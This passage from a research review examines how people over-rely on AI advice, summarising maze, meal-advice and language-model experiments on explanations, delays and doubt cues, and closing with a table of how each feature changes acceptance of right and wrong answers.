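where V is the value of being right instead of wrong and C is the cost of the check in time and effort. The part in square brackets is the improvement in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a check repairs 40% of its mistakes without ruining any right answers. The check then improves accuracy by 0.05 × 0.4, or two percentage points. If a mistake would cost $10, the check is worth 20 cents, and few people would spend five minutes on it. If a mistake would cost $10,000, the check is worth $200.

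Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI system suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, this route went through a wall, so they could find the mistake by following the route with their eyes.

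The highlighted route reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium ones. A small maze takes little effort to solve, but following a highlighted line through a large maze is much easier than solving it. The researchers had expected the benefit to appear in medium mazes too, so the theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not the maze size at which it would start.

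In further experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted route instead of written directions like "left, up, right, up". They also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer paid more, which is consistent with the effect of rewards and feedback in Shaw and Nave's work.

The same account explains why so few people opened Theta's links. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't, and they got the same pay whether they were right or wrong. Palod and colleagues did pay for accuracy, but their participants couldn't check a physics derivation with a reasonable amount of effort.

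However, people can only act on how likely they think a mistake is. If a long or confident answer makes a 20% chance of error feel like 2%, checking will seem pointless even to someone who carefully weighs the effort against the benefit. Explanations from language models are also harder to check than highlighted routes, because the route in a wrong maze solution always hit a wall, while a wrong answer about medicine may come with an explanation that has no visible fault.

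Developers could make answers easier to check by giving evidence that readers can test quickly, such as a quotation from the source next to a factual claim, so the reader doesn't have to search a whole page. Kim and colleagues suggest placing links above the explanation and highlighting contradictions that software has detected, but they didn't test either idea.

### Making people think first

Another remedy is to delay the system's answer until people have done some thinking themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system, not a language model, gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people had to answer before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. Others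 had to wait 30 seconds for the advice or click a button to see it.

When the advice about which ingredient to remove was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if the advice and its explanation appeared immediately, and 48% of the time with these designs. The share who picked the right ingredient was 8% with immediate advice and 27% with these designs, still below the 49% among people who had no advice.

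Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the delay, at 57% and 56%. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these averages imply that people followed right advice about 67% of the time with the delay and 72% without it. The designs made people reject more advice of both kinds, but especially wrong advice, so the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice rose from about 8 points to 19. With a more accurate AI system, the loss from rejecting right advice could outweigh the gain from rejecting wrong advice.

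The three designs didn't differ clearly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Answering first should still give a person whose answer differs from the model's a specific reason to look again. But it won't help someone who makes the same mistake as the model, and someone who knows nothing about the question can only guess.

Answering first also makes asking a model much less convenient, since users have to do the task themselves even when the model is right. People rated the delayed systems as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. Across the study, people who trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings could therefore pick the one that lets the most mistakes through.

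In 2025, de Jong and colleagues proposed partial explanations as another way to make people think. The system shows only part of its explanation and leaves the user to work out the rest. In a maze, for example, it might highlight the first half of a route, and the user has to check whether that route can reach the exit. This takes less work than solving the whole problem, but the user must be able to finish the reasoning.

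Reducing over-trust in language models is easier than helping people judge when to trust them. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which several interventions made people rely less on wrong advice from language models but didn't make their reliance more appropriate overall.

### Effects on wrong and right answers

The percentages in the table show how often people accepted answers without the feature and then with it. The experiments used different questions and participants, so the changes in acceptance rates are more comparable across experiments than the rates themselves.

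| Feature | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that is easy to read | Probably more | Probably more | Reber and Schwarz, using short statements |
| Longer explanation | More confidence, acceptance not measured separately | More confidence, acceptance not measured separately | Steyvers and colleagues |
| Explanation without links | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% | Kim and colleagues |
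| Links without an explanation | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | Kim and colleagues |
| Contradiction in the explanation | 83% → 70% | Not tested | Kim and colleagues |
| Reasoning trace | 54% → 54% | 60% → 75% | Palod and colleagues |
| Arguments for and against | 54% → 47%, possibly chance | 60% → 68%, possibly chance | Palod and colleagues |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 67% → 52% | 89% → 90% | *I'm Not Sure, But…* |
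| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 67% → 60% | 89% → 89% | *I'm Not Sure, But…* |
| Confident tone | Little change in agreement, but fewer reported errors | Little change in agreement | *Critical or Compliant?* |
| Highlighted route in a large maze | Fewer | Not reported separately, but overall accuracy rose | Vasconcelos and colleagues |
| Delay or a first answer from the user | 64% → 48% | About 72% → 67%, inferred from averages | Buçinca and colleagues |
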